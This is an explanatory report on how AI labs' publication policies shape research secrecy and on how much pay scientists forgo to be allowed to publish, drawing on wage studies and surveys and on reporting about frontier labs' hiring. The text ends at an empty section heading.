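# How Employers' Publication Policies Affect the Secrecy of Frontier AI Research

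## What is a publication policy, and what can a lab keep secret?

A publication policy is an employer's set of rules on which research results its staff may disclose, when, and after what review. Universities, companies and government laboratories all have one, written or not. In artificial intelligence, these rules affect hiring as well as secrecy. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026), only a relatively small group of researchers and engineers has the experience to train and improve frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. These people also change employers. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left; by the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. An employer that wants secrecy has to recruit from this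 group, and many of its members could work somewhere that lets them publish.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is an example of a secretive lab. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the start-up to build AI far beyond human ability before releasing any product. In mid-2025 it had about 20 employees and was valued at around $30 billion, according to Technology Magazine (2025). It had no product or public roadmap, CTech reported, and its website was a single page of text. The Wall Street Journal reported that SSI discouraged staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and told job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks phone signals (reproduced by the blogger lennxa in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*).

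Researchers good enough for SSI have other offers, possibly including one from AMI Labs, the start-up of machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes AMI as a "third path" beside the American and Chinese technology giants. AMI says it will publish its findings and release much of its code, though VKTR notes that this promise has not yet been tested. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to stay out of Big Tech and publish openly.

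None of this stopped SSI from hiring. Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* lists among its recruits a mathematics graduate who had won first prize in an international student competition three times. It also says that SSI had by then suspended hiring, so the company's small headcount doesn't prove that secrecy drove people away. Evidence is needed to determine how much more such a project has to pay, or how many people it loses to other employers, because of its secrecy.

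### From open to closed by default

Suppose a researcher finds a change to the training procedure that produces an equally good model with a tenth less computing. Where she works determines what she may do with that finding.

Under an open-publication policy, a researcher may publish without having to persuade anyone first, unless there is a specific reason against it. She writes the paper, posts it on a preprint server (a website where researchers put papers before peer review), presents it at a conference and perhaps releases the code.

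Many employers also require a review before publication. A manager, lawyer or committee may clear the draft, cut it or block it, and the decision depends heavily on what they think publication is for. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, Hertzmann, a researcher with long experience of company labs, recalls a lawyer who balked at inventing something and immediately telling every competitor. AI companies' terms for outside evaluators, who test their models for risks, show how widely review can vary in strictness. OpenAI says that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A company can take either approach to its own employees'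 papers.

An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to release it. With a six-month embargo, our researcher knows that her paper will come out and when, but someone elsewhere might find the same trick and publish first. Google reportedly adopted a looser rule in 2023, which was worse for the researcher because it set no release date. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the Washington Post, says that papers had to wait until the company had had the chance to use their findings in its products.

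Selective publishing means releasing some results and withholding those that the employer judges commercially valuable or dangerous. The researcher might publish a study of how models fail at arithmetic but keep her training trick secret. Such a lab can look open because it keeps publishing papers, so the number of papers is a poor measure of its secrecy. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reports an observation by Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) that the big companies still published many AI papers, but those papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models work.

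Under a closed-by-default policy, results stay inside the lab unless someone approves their release. This differs from review in an otherwise open lab, where a reviewer needs a reason to stop a paper. Here the author needs someone senior to take the trouble to release it, so a busy manager who does nothing has in effect refused. The author can still write internal reports for colleagues and put them in a company-only repository, which Hertzmann calls the whitepaper model.

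A single employer may apply several of these rules at once, such as an open one for safety research and a closed one for training methods. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which is a matter of degree. A developer can be open about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and secretive about the rest. No company has come near the extreme Bostrom imagined, a lab with webcams and microphones always on so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings.

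By this measure, the leading developers around 2016 were highly but not maximally open, according to Bostrom. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, as academics did. They sometimes released the source code too, and all four companies gave away software platforms for building machine-learning systems. Staff and interns also spread ideas as they moved between organizations. Many other firms were more secretive, particularly those whose AI work was closer to applications.

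Albergotti found that by early 2024, after OpenAI and Google had tightened their rules, employees at the top firms had been told to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Between those two editions, however, the index's compilers revised the criteria and added four companies that scored poorly.

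### What there is to hide

A lab's most obvious secret is its model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on laboratory security, describes a finished model as a large file on a computer. Papers do not contain that file, so a lab can publish everything it knows about method and still keep its model secret. Conversely, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download weights, yet Stanford HAI rates all three as quite opaque about their practices, and Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4. A researcher who cares about publishing therefore should not assume that a lab with open weights has an open-publication policy.

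A lab may publish a paper with or without the source code (the programs that prepare the data and train and run the model). Competitors can still learn what to try from a paper without code, but they have more work to do.

A paper can, however, give away most of the value of an algorithmic insight, because such papers are written to explain methods. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that improves models or makes them cheaper to train or run, as distinct from the trained model itself. The standard example is Google's *Attention Is All You Need*, which set out the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of those models, including OpenAI's GPT. Fox Business reports that Google's 2023 rule was partly a response to concern that its papers had helped a rival build ChatGPT.

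*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, notes that a single insight could allow powerful models to be trained with fewer resources or unlock new capabilities. It adds that such insights increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. Insights are also harder to protect, because they aren't contained in a single file that can be guarded. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that they are spread across source code, documentation, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that some can be passed on through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The study nevertheless calls the problem tractable and says that many frontier developers may already have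 the more basic protections in place.

The law gives a company one more reason to hesitate before a release. Trade secrets have become the default protection for algorithms and source code, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because copyright and patents serve badly. To count as a trade secret, information must not be generally known, must bring its holder economic value for that reason, and must be the subject of reasonable precautions. A published method fails at the first condition. An employer who withholds a paper can change its mind next year, but one who releases it cannot. (A company may publish and hold a patent, and Bostrom takes care to define the openness that attracts researchers as refraining from trade secrecy, though not necessarily from patenting.)

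Even a detailed paper does not fully convey its researchers' tacit knowledge, or know-how. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says the most coveted researchers bring not only the technical knowledge in papers or code but also judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. A publication policy does little to contain tacit knowledge, because researchers take it with them when they leave.

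In testimony to the United States Senate, Toner (2026) lists models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware as intellectual property that American AI companies stand to lose. A paper could describe the training data in full, but hardly any do. Of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index, Stanford HAI found that only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data.

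Capabilities, meaning what a model can do, stay secret only briefly, because companies announce them when they sell the product. But an internal model may exist for months before that, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out. During those months, a paper or an evaluation report could disclose how far ahead a lab is. The public objection to secrecy is strongest here, because outsiders need to know about dangerous capabilities. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

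The last things a lab can keep secret are its plans and, at the extreme, its existence. Researchers do not normally write their employer's strategy into a paper, but they do include their names, affiliation and topic, and a patient reader can learn a good deal from those. Hertzmann repeats a second-hand story about the origins of Microsoft's Kinect, a games controller that tracks the player's body. The product team could not work out how to estimate a body's pose from the sensor's readings, so they searched the published literature and noticed that some of the best papers listed Microsoft Research as the affiliation. A company's competitors can find out who is working on what in the same way. SSI's advice to its staff about LinkedIn is therefore more reasonable than it may look, because a list of twenty names, with their past papers, would be a fair guide to what the company is trying.

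### Why researchers want to publish

One reason to publish is that it can improve the work, by bringing criticism that is hard to get any other way. Hertzmann describes a paper that SIGGRAPH, a leading graphics conference, rejected in 2004, partly for a crude treatment of centre-of-mass forces that he and his co-authors had thought inessential. They fixed it, the conference accepted the paper the next year, and he considers the new version far better. He expects internal reports to produce much worse research on average, because researchers don't have to convince anyone outside and can easily think their own work is great. He makes an exception for development aimed at a single goal, such as putting a person on the moon, which he says can do without publishing. An industry executive told Globes that everyone at SSI works on one common project. If so, SSI may lose less by not publishing than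 a lab with many open-ended projects would.

A second motive for publishing is credit. A published result carries its authors' names and may bring them recognition, invitations and awards, which employers use to judge how well a researcher is doing. An internal report earns credit only from the people allowed to read it.

Publishing also lets researchers show their ability to peers and future employers, which is called skill signalling. Bostrom takes the idea from studies of open-source software, where programmers contribute unpaid work partly because it demonstrates skill and may raise their market value. He thinks the same motive strongly influences many AI researchers, especially the most talented young ones, who have the most to gain from being noticed. In his view, this gives employers a selfish reason to allow publication. The argument is plausible, but he gives no measurement of how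 strong the motive is among AI researchers.

Companies' job offers are some evidence that researchers want to publish. Albergotti writes that for about a decade, large technology firms drew academics away from universities with bigger salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing. If a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team is right, the firms had little need to make that promise to please investors. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* (2026) reports the preprint's finding that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion had never led a published paper, and that a company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017). The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and its findings cover such a mixed group of companies that they may not hold for frontier labs.

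Last, many scientists want to add to what everyone knows. The sociologist Robert Merton called the idea that findings belong to the community the "communist norm" of science. This norm probably matters more to someone who has spent ten years in a university than to someone who has always worked in industry, and a person who comes to believe that the findings are dangerous can turn against sharing them, as Sutskever did. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, he said that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, and that if one expects AI to become extremely potent, "it just does not make sense to open-source", according to Fox Business. A researcher who agrees with him gives up less by joining a closed project, and may prefer one.

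## How much pay will scientists give up to be allowed to publish?

Some researchers will require more pay to work at a lab that forbids publishing than to take an otherwise equal job that allows it. This extra pay is the publishing premium. A lab would hardly notice a premium of 2%, but at 50% it would have to think hard about which results were worth hiding. Economists have tried to measure the premium by comparing the salaries that different employers offered to the same scientist, and by asking scientists how much extra pay they would want. Most of those scientists worked outside AI, and many were biologists.

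Some economists state the same gap as a discount at the open employer, which gives a different percentage because it is measured against the closed employer's pay. If a closed firm offers $80,000 and an open firm offers $60,000 for the same work, the open firm's discount is 25% and the closed firm's premium is 33%. In general, a discount of d corresponds to a premium of d/(1 − d).

### Why average pay misleads

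Comparing average pay at firms that allow publishing with average pay at firms that forbid it can give the wrong estimate of how much pay scientists give up to publish, as Stern (1999) explained in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* He gave two reasons why a profit-seeking firm might let its scientists publish. Scientists may like publishing enough to accept less pay, which he called the preference effect. The firm may also do better research, because scientists who take part in the academic community hear about discoveries earlier and can judge them better. This second effect, which he called the productivity effect, can raise pay at firms that allow publishing, since scientists who make a firm more productive can bargain for a share of the gain.

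In Stern's model, the salary that a scientist can command is

w = β₀γ + (φβ − α)γS

Here γ is her ability, and S is 1 at an open firm and 0 at a closed one. β₀ is what a unit of ability is worth to any firm, β is the extra that it is worth at an open firm, and φ is the share of that extra which she manages to bargain for. α is the value she places on openness, again per unit of ability. If α is larger than φβ, open firms pay less for the same person. (By an open firm, Stern means one that lets its scientists publish and also gives them some choice over their projects, a combination that causes trouble later.)

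Ability appears in every term because a few very able scientists get most of the credit for discoveries, so they have more to gain from publishing. Their employers also gain more, while the costs of openness, such as conference travel and staff to approve papers, stay much the same whoever the firm hires. Firms that expect to attract able scientists are therefore more likely to allow publishing.

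Suppose two biologists, Ana and Ben, each have offers from a closed firm and an open one. Ana, who is abler, could earn $100,000 at the closed firm or $80,000 at the open one. Ben could earn $70,000 or $56,000. Each would give up a fifth of the closed firm's salary to publish. But if Ana works at the open firm and Ben at the closed one, an economist who sees only their salaries will find that the open firm pays $10,000 more, and may wrongly conclude that scientists are paid extra to publish.

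In Stern's data, the raw figure wrongly suggested that scientists gave up no pay, but selection can also exaggerate how much they give up. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) examined the pay gap between universities and industry and found that it shrank from 28% to 13% after accounting for personal characteristics and for who chooses which career.

### Several offers to the same person

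Economists often use education to control for ability, but everyone in this market has a doctorate. They can also follow people who change jobs. But those people may have left because the old job suited them badly, so their experience can overstate what an average worker would gain by moving.

Stern solved this problem by using the offers that a scientist turns down as well as the one she accepts. Many scientists looking for a first permanent job hold several offers at once, and a scientist's ability is the same across all her offers. A formal offer also commits the firm, so the salary offered is one the firm is willing to pay.

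Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates, most of whom were finishing postdoctoral fellowships. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their CVs. In all, 107 people reported 223 job offers. After he dropped non-research jobs and people with only one offer, 66 people and 166 offers remained, and 123 of those offers had usable salary data. The average salary was about $62,000.

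He then regressed the logarithm of salary on whether the job came with permission to publish. In all but the baseline version, he gave each person a separate intercept, known as a fixed effect, so that the estimate depends only on differences between offers to the same person. The table gives his coefficients, with standard errors in brackets, and the equivalent percentages.

| Comparison | Coefficient on permission to publish | Pay at the open employer | Pay at the closed employer |
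| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All offers, regardless of who received them | 0.03 (0.18) | 3% higher | 3% lower |
| Offers to the same person | −0.27 (0.11) | 24% lower | 31% higher |
| Same, allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 (0.10) | 21% lower | 27% higher |
| Same, allowing also for type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% lower | 20% higher |
| Same, non-academic offers only | −0.14 (0.08) | 13% lower | 15% higher |

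Permission to publish has almost no relation to pay until Stern compares each person's offers with one another. It then goes with substantially lower pay, and the difference survives, in reduced form, when he leaves out universities and postdoctoral posts. (His text counts medical centres as non-academic and a note to his table excludes them. The last row covers 84 offers, and only 74 in the whole sample came from firms or government laboratories, so the medical centres must be in.)

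People usually cite a figure of 25% from this study, but Stern stated it in two ways that are not equivalent. In the abstract, he wrote that firms that allow publishing get a 25% discount on wages, which means that firms that forbid it pay 33% more. In the introduction, he wrote that firms that forbid publishing pay a 25% premium, which means a discount of only 20%. A 33% premium is slightly above the largest estimate in the table, and the estimates with the fullest controls are 20% and 15%.

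In the abstract of the revised version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, published in *Management Science* in 2004, Stern still reports a negative relationship between pay and openness but no longer gives the 25% figure. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, her notes for an MIT economics course, gives the later estimate as −0.19, from 164 offers to 66 people, and reads it as a 20% discount. Converted exactly, it means that open employers pay 17% less than closed ones, or equivalently that closed employers pay 21% more. So for this group of biologists, about a fifth more pay at the closed employer is a better summary than a third.

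That number depends on at most about eleven biologists. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, which leaves ten or eleven that did not, and the difference in pay can be estimated only from biologists who had both kinds of offer. Given its standard error, the simplest within-person estimate is consistent with a premium anywhere from about 6% to 63%. With the fullest controls, the estimates fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Stern advised caution because the sample was small.

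It is also unclear how much of the pay gap is due to permission to publish. Jobs that forbid publishing may differ in other ways that scientists dislike, such as duller projects or less freedom. When Stern included several of these features in one regression, the coefficient on permission to publish shrank to −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11, while the coefficient on permission to continue one's own research was −0.17. He could not separate the effect of permission to publish from that of the strength of incentives to publish, though the two together still went with lower pay. Of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked the best-paid job first for flexibility in choosing projects, which also suggests that jobs with more freedom paid less.

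According to Williams, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein cited Stern's work as evidence that scientists want extra pay for giving up creative control, meaning the right to decide what to work on and how. If they were right, a secretive lab could avoid some of that extra pay by giving its researchers more say over their projects, though it still couldn't offer them a public record of their work.

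The method also assumes that the offers are equally serious and that open firms are no better than closed ones at judging candidates. Williams reports that in the journal version Stern found accepted and rejected offers comparable, and people with one offer similar to people with several. These findings are reassuring, but in her lecture slides Williams also asks how well he controls for job type. She adds that the preference effect could reflect skill signalling rather than a liking for publishing itself.

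### Asking scientists for their price

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists to consider industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish, and to state their reservation wage, the lowest salary they would accept, for each. Someone who would take the open job for $90,000 and the closed one for $99,000 has a publishing premium of 10%. This method can give a different premium for each respondent, whereas Stern's gives one average for everyone. It also works for people who never receive an offer from a closed firm.

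The premiums varied widely. Many respondents seemed to care little about publishing, and some appeared to see it as a burden. Presumably they would want no compensation for a ban and might even welcome it. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), a working paper on the survey, reports that the people heading for industry cared particularly little, and that many applicants would not accept lower pay for a job that let them publish. A firm that wants such people to write papers may have to pay them for it.

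The later study, Sauermann and Roach's *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), covered more fields, using data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay. These people were already inclined towards industry, so it would be a mistake to apply that figure to scientists in general. Some candidates would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money.

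Candidates who thought themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted a larger premium to give up publishing. Self-assessed ability is a doubtful measure, since people who overrate themselves may also ask for too much, but the result for top institutions doesn't depend on self-assessment. These candidates were more expensive to hire even when they could publish. Suppose an average scientist asks for $90,000 with publishing and $95,000 without, while a stronger one asks for $120,000 and $140,000. A firm that allows publishing still pays more for the stronger scientist, and a firm that forbids it pays that higher salary plus a premium of $20,000 instead of $5,000.

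Sauermann and Roach conclude in *The Price of Silence* that a firm can keep secrets without paying much extra if it attracts scientists who care little about publishing, but that such scientists are likely to be less able on average. They add that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering the chance to publish. That last claim is too strong, because abler scientists tend to want more extra pay for giving up publishing, but some excellent ones do not mind secrecy, as SSI's hiring suggests. A closed employer does still have fewer of the best people to choose from.

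The premium also depended on what people wanted from publishing. In the 2014 study, it was higher for candidates who valued recognition from their peers or contributing to society and lower for those who cared more about money. Life scientists' reasons for publishing predicted their premiums even when the researchers held constant how important publishing was to them. Sauermann and Roach suggest that this may be because money is a better substitute for some benefits of publishing than for others. Someone who publishes to get a higher-paid job later may be satisfied with higher pay now, while someone who wants to advance science may not be. This also matters to employers that allow publishing, because scientists who accept lower pay so that their papers can impress other firms may ask for a raise or leave once those papers are published.

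### Why the two methods can disagree

The most obvious difference is that survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, whereas Stern's employers were offering real salaries. A PhD candidate answering a survey may exaggerate her devotion to open science, or may say she would happily give up publishing because she hasn't yet seen colleagues win prizes for work like hers. However, Stern's data show only what firms offered, not what candidates would have accepted.

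Researchers can partly correct for the imprecision of survey answers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) asked scientists to choose between salary and other benefits, such as $1 million of unrestricted research funding in exchange for a smaller salary over five years. It also asked what they would pay for high-speed internet at home, and used the answers to control for each person's general tendency to name high or low figures. A survey about giving up pay to publish could use the same correction.

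The other difference is between the average scientist and the marginal hire, the last person an employer needs in order to fill its jobs. In a hypothetical group of ten equally able candidates, four would accept a closed job at no extra pay, five would want premiums of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and one would refuse at any price. The average premium among the nine who would accept is about 13%, but the premium an employer must pay depends on how many people it needs. A lab that wants three people can hire them at the ordinary salary if it can find the ones who don't need a premium. A lab that wants seven and pays everyone the same must offer 20% more, including to the four who would have come without a premium. It could negotiate separately with each candidate, but then those four would have a reason to pretend they cared about publishing.

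The extra pay an employer must offer for secrecy therefore depends on how many people it needs and how well it can identify those who don't mind secrecy. A lab as small as SSI can be very selective. A company that wants hundreds of equally good researchers would probably have to recruit some who would much rather publish.

This makes the results hard to reconcile. Fewer than one in ten of the job offers Stern studied forbade publishing. If over a third of industry-bound scientists would give up publishing without extra pay, employers should have been able to fill those jobs without paying a premium, yet Stern found a premium.

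His biologists may have been unusually attached to publishing, since nearly all had long academic training and many came from strong institutions. The firms that forbade publishing may also have been unable to tell who cared about it, and so made generous offers to people who would have accepted less. Or the extra pay may have compensated for other restrictions that came with the ban, on which projects scientists could choose. The estimate is based on at most eleven people, so it may also be due to chance. The survey results show better how much individuals differ, while the offers are better evidence that some employers did pay more.

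### How far this carries over to frontier AI

A search found no study that measures the publishing premium among AI researchers. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), an analysis of job advertisements, reports that there is little empirical work on how firms combine pay with other rewards to recruit people with AI skills. It found that adverts for AI jobs were more likely than comparable ones to mention parental leave, an inclusive culture and remote work. Those benefits are easier to count in an advert than freedom to publish, and most of the jobs in such a sample have little to do with frontier research.

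The closest evidence on AI concerns firms' behaviour. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed combined 200 million job posts with 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry and found that recruitment efforts increased the number of AI papers that firms published, mainly in the fields where they were trying to hire. This is what one would expect if firms used publication to attract scientists, but it does not measure how much more they would have had to pay if they had published nothing.

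Publishing also appears to help an AI researcher's career. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A young researcher who gives up publishing loses some of that chance, so she has a financial reason to ask for a premium even if she doesn't enjoy publishing. The study doesn't measure how much another paper is worth to someone who already works at a top firm and whose colleagues and rivals know what she can do.

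Frontier AI researchers earn far more than Stern's biologists did, so it is risky to apply his percentage to them. In his model, the percentage discount at an open firm is (α − φβ)/β₀, which does not depend on ability. If AI researchers earn more purely because they are more able, the discount in dollars should grow in line with their pay and the percentage should stay the same. If they earn more because companies now place a higher value on the same ability, β₀ has risen, the dollar discount need not have changed, and the percentage should fall.

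In the earlier example, a closed firm pays $80,000 and an open one pays $60,000, a discount of 25%. A researcher who could earn $1 million at a closed lab would accept $750,000 to publish if she gave up the same percentage, or $980,000 if she gave up the same $20,000, which is only 2% of her pay. The answer probably lies in between, because people with more money tend to spend more on things they like, but that range is too wide to help a lab much in planning its payroll.

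Some other differences suggest that frontier researchers would give up more pay to publish, and others suggest less. Frontier researchers are among the most able people in their field, and both research teams expected publishing to be more valuable to abler researchers. But they are also further into their careers than Stern's biologists or the PhD candidates, and a researcher with an established reputation gains less from another paper. Those who share Sutskever's view of openness would want no compensation for not publishing.

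A complete ban on publishing may also be the wrong comparison for AI labs. Stern recorded whether a job came with permission to publish, but most jobs at AI labs do not fit neatly into either category. Researchers under selective publishing or an embargo give up less than those who can publish nothing, so an estimate for a complete ban would overstate the extra pay needed to make up for these milder policies.

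Stern's method would work for AI researchers who hold several offers, and a modern version could also cover embargoes and partial restrictions. It would need to measure the value of equity, since Stern recorded only whether a job came with stock options. In one of his regressions, offers with options also had base salaries about 28% higher than other offers to the same person. At an AI start-up, shares can be a large part of what a new researcher expects to earn, and their value is uncertain when she signs. A closed lab could therefore match its rivals' salaries and still use stock to compensate researchers for not publishing.

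## What decides where frontier AI researchers work?

A researcher chooses between whole job offers, and freedom to publish is only one part of each. Suppose a new PhD could join a university where she may publish everything, or a company that will review her papers but pay her twice as much and give her far more computing power. If she joins the company, she evidently preferred its offer as a whole, but her choice doesn't show whether she was indifferent to the review or disliked it and took the job anyway. Asking her would help, though people tend to give noble reasons for their choices. AI researchers' statements and their job moves suggest rather different things about how much publishing matters to them.

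### What researchers say they want

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) draws on interviews with twelve machine-learning researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain, held in the summer of 2016, when the big labs published freely. The researchers gave freedom and choice as their main reasons for working in either academia or industry. Everyone in industry still cared about publishing, although some, particularly at start-ups, recognised that they might not be able to prioritise it. One saw publishing as the "prize" for their start-up's success. Another had picked an employer partly because it let them keep telling outsiders what they were doing, and a third said that labs could get a bad reputation for not being open enough.

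The twelve interviewees had recommended one another for interview, and Work warns against treating them as representative. They also meant different things by freedom. One had found universities more constraining than industry because academics are always under pressure to produce the next paper. Another was leaving a company for a university because the company had turned towards outside clients and its research had become short-term. A lab that forbids publishing but leaves people alone to work on hard problems might have appealed to the first.

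Surveys provide limited evidence on this question. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. About 89% of all respondents and 62% of those in industry described their job as "publication-oriented". But the survey was aimed at people who had recently published, so it would have missed most of those whose employers didn't let them publish. It also asked what respondents' jobs were like, not what they would give up to keep publishing.

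In 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. It also listed money, status, ambition and ideological differences, but didn't mention publishing. This is weak evidence that researchers have stopped caring about publishing, because it is one news article and mostly covers moves between leading labs, several of which had by then restricted publication. If every offer comes with the same restriction, it can't determine which one a researcher accepts, however much they dislike it.

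### Pay and equity

Industry's advantage in pay has grown enormously, at least at the top. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched the authors of scientific papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In 2001, a researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings made $595,000 in industry or $301,000 in a university. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, so the gap had grown about fivefold, to $1.5 million a year. (All these amounts are in 2015 dollars. They leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so the true gap was probably larger.)

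Most researchers faced a much smaller pay gap between industry and universities. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. This measure of average pay reduces the influence of very high salaries.

These averages have the same weakness as the raw figures in Stern's study of biologists, because the people who go into industry may differ from those who stay. Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left a university for industry with others of the same age and field who moved to another university. Those who went into industry ended up earning 63% more relative to the others. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was only 23%.

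That 63% does not isolate a publishing premium, because a move to industry also changes a researcher's computing power, colleagues, teaching duties and need to apply for grants. The people who moved may also have been the ones who cared least about publishing.

Pay at the leading labs has risen greatly since the period those data cover. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. That average includes managers and other staff who do no research, and a few very large awards could have raised it well above what a typical employee received.

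In China, elite specialists can earn 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the talent market, says ordinary algorithm researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan, roughly $280,000 to $420,000. One of them said the lowest pay such researchers would accept had doubled in a year. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports monthly salaries of up to 90,000 shekels before tax, plus stock options.

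The best-known pay figures are unreliable. In 2025, Meta was reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese essay on AI pay, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. Forbes Hrvatska's *Velike tehnološke tvrtke žele privući najbolje stručnjake* also warns that some published pay figures are disputed or unverified. It says that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, which helps explain why companies would offer so much.

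High pay seems to work better for recruiting researchers than for keeping them. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to counts by a group called People in AI that 宁 cites. Axios reports that several prized recruits to Meta's superintelligence group soon left, some for OpenAI. They may have left for even more money, so this doesn't prove that they wanted something else. But a lab that plans to compensate researchers for secrecy with one large payment at the start should worry that they may leave after receiving it.

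### Computing, problems and colleagues

Some research requires computing power and data that universities don't have. One of Work's interviewees said so in 2016 about research on very large datasets, though others in industry played down the advantage because they still had to prove their results on public data. If a researcher can test her ideas only on thousands of chips, a university may be no substitute for a secretive company, even if it would let her publish whatever she liked.

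Researchers' moves fit this explanation without proving it. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) found that academics were more likely to go into industry if they worked on deep learning, the data-intensive methods behind modern AI, or if their papers had more citations on average. Deep-learning researchers may have moved because they needed industry's computing power, or people who wanted industry careers may have chosen deep learning. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and acknowledge that they could not separate these two explanations.

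Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share who moved to other firms stayed at 2.6%. They point out that the transformer works better with more data and computing, which the big technology companies had. However, they counted a firm as long-established only once it was about 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so some of the rise may come from Google changing categories. Meta, founded in 2004, would have counted among the other firms throughout.

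Choice of research problem is harder to measure, but people mention it often. Among Stern's biologists, lower pay was more clearly associated with permission to continue one's own research than with permission to publish. In AI, the problems researchers most want to work on may exist only inside a few labs. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, she said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve later ones. Her stated reasons and the reported project are both plausible motives, and neither concerns publishing.

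Researchers may also follow people they want to work with, since they often arrive at a new employer together. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, in a year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. Those 30 may have moved as a group, but Tencent was hiring heavily at the time, so it is equally possible that each of them separately accepted a generous offer.

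Some researchers care about an employer's mission, and others can easily claim to. Axios reports, citing a source, that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, interviewers can't simply take a candidate's word that they care about the mission, even at a lab known for it. An employer's mission can also lead researchers to rule it out. *Work* reports that researchers in both universities and companies said they disliked military funding, and one said it had contributed to their decision to leave a non-profit that accepted it. Such a researcher might turn down a secret government project regardless of the pay or the freedom to publish.

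### Immigration status

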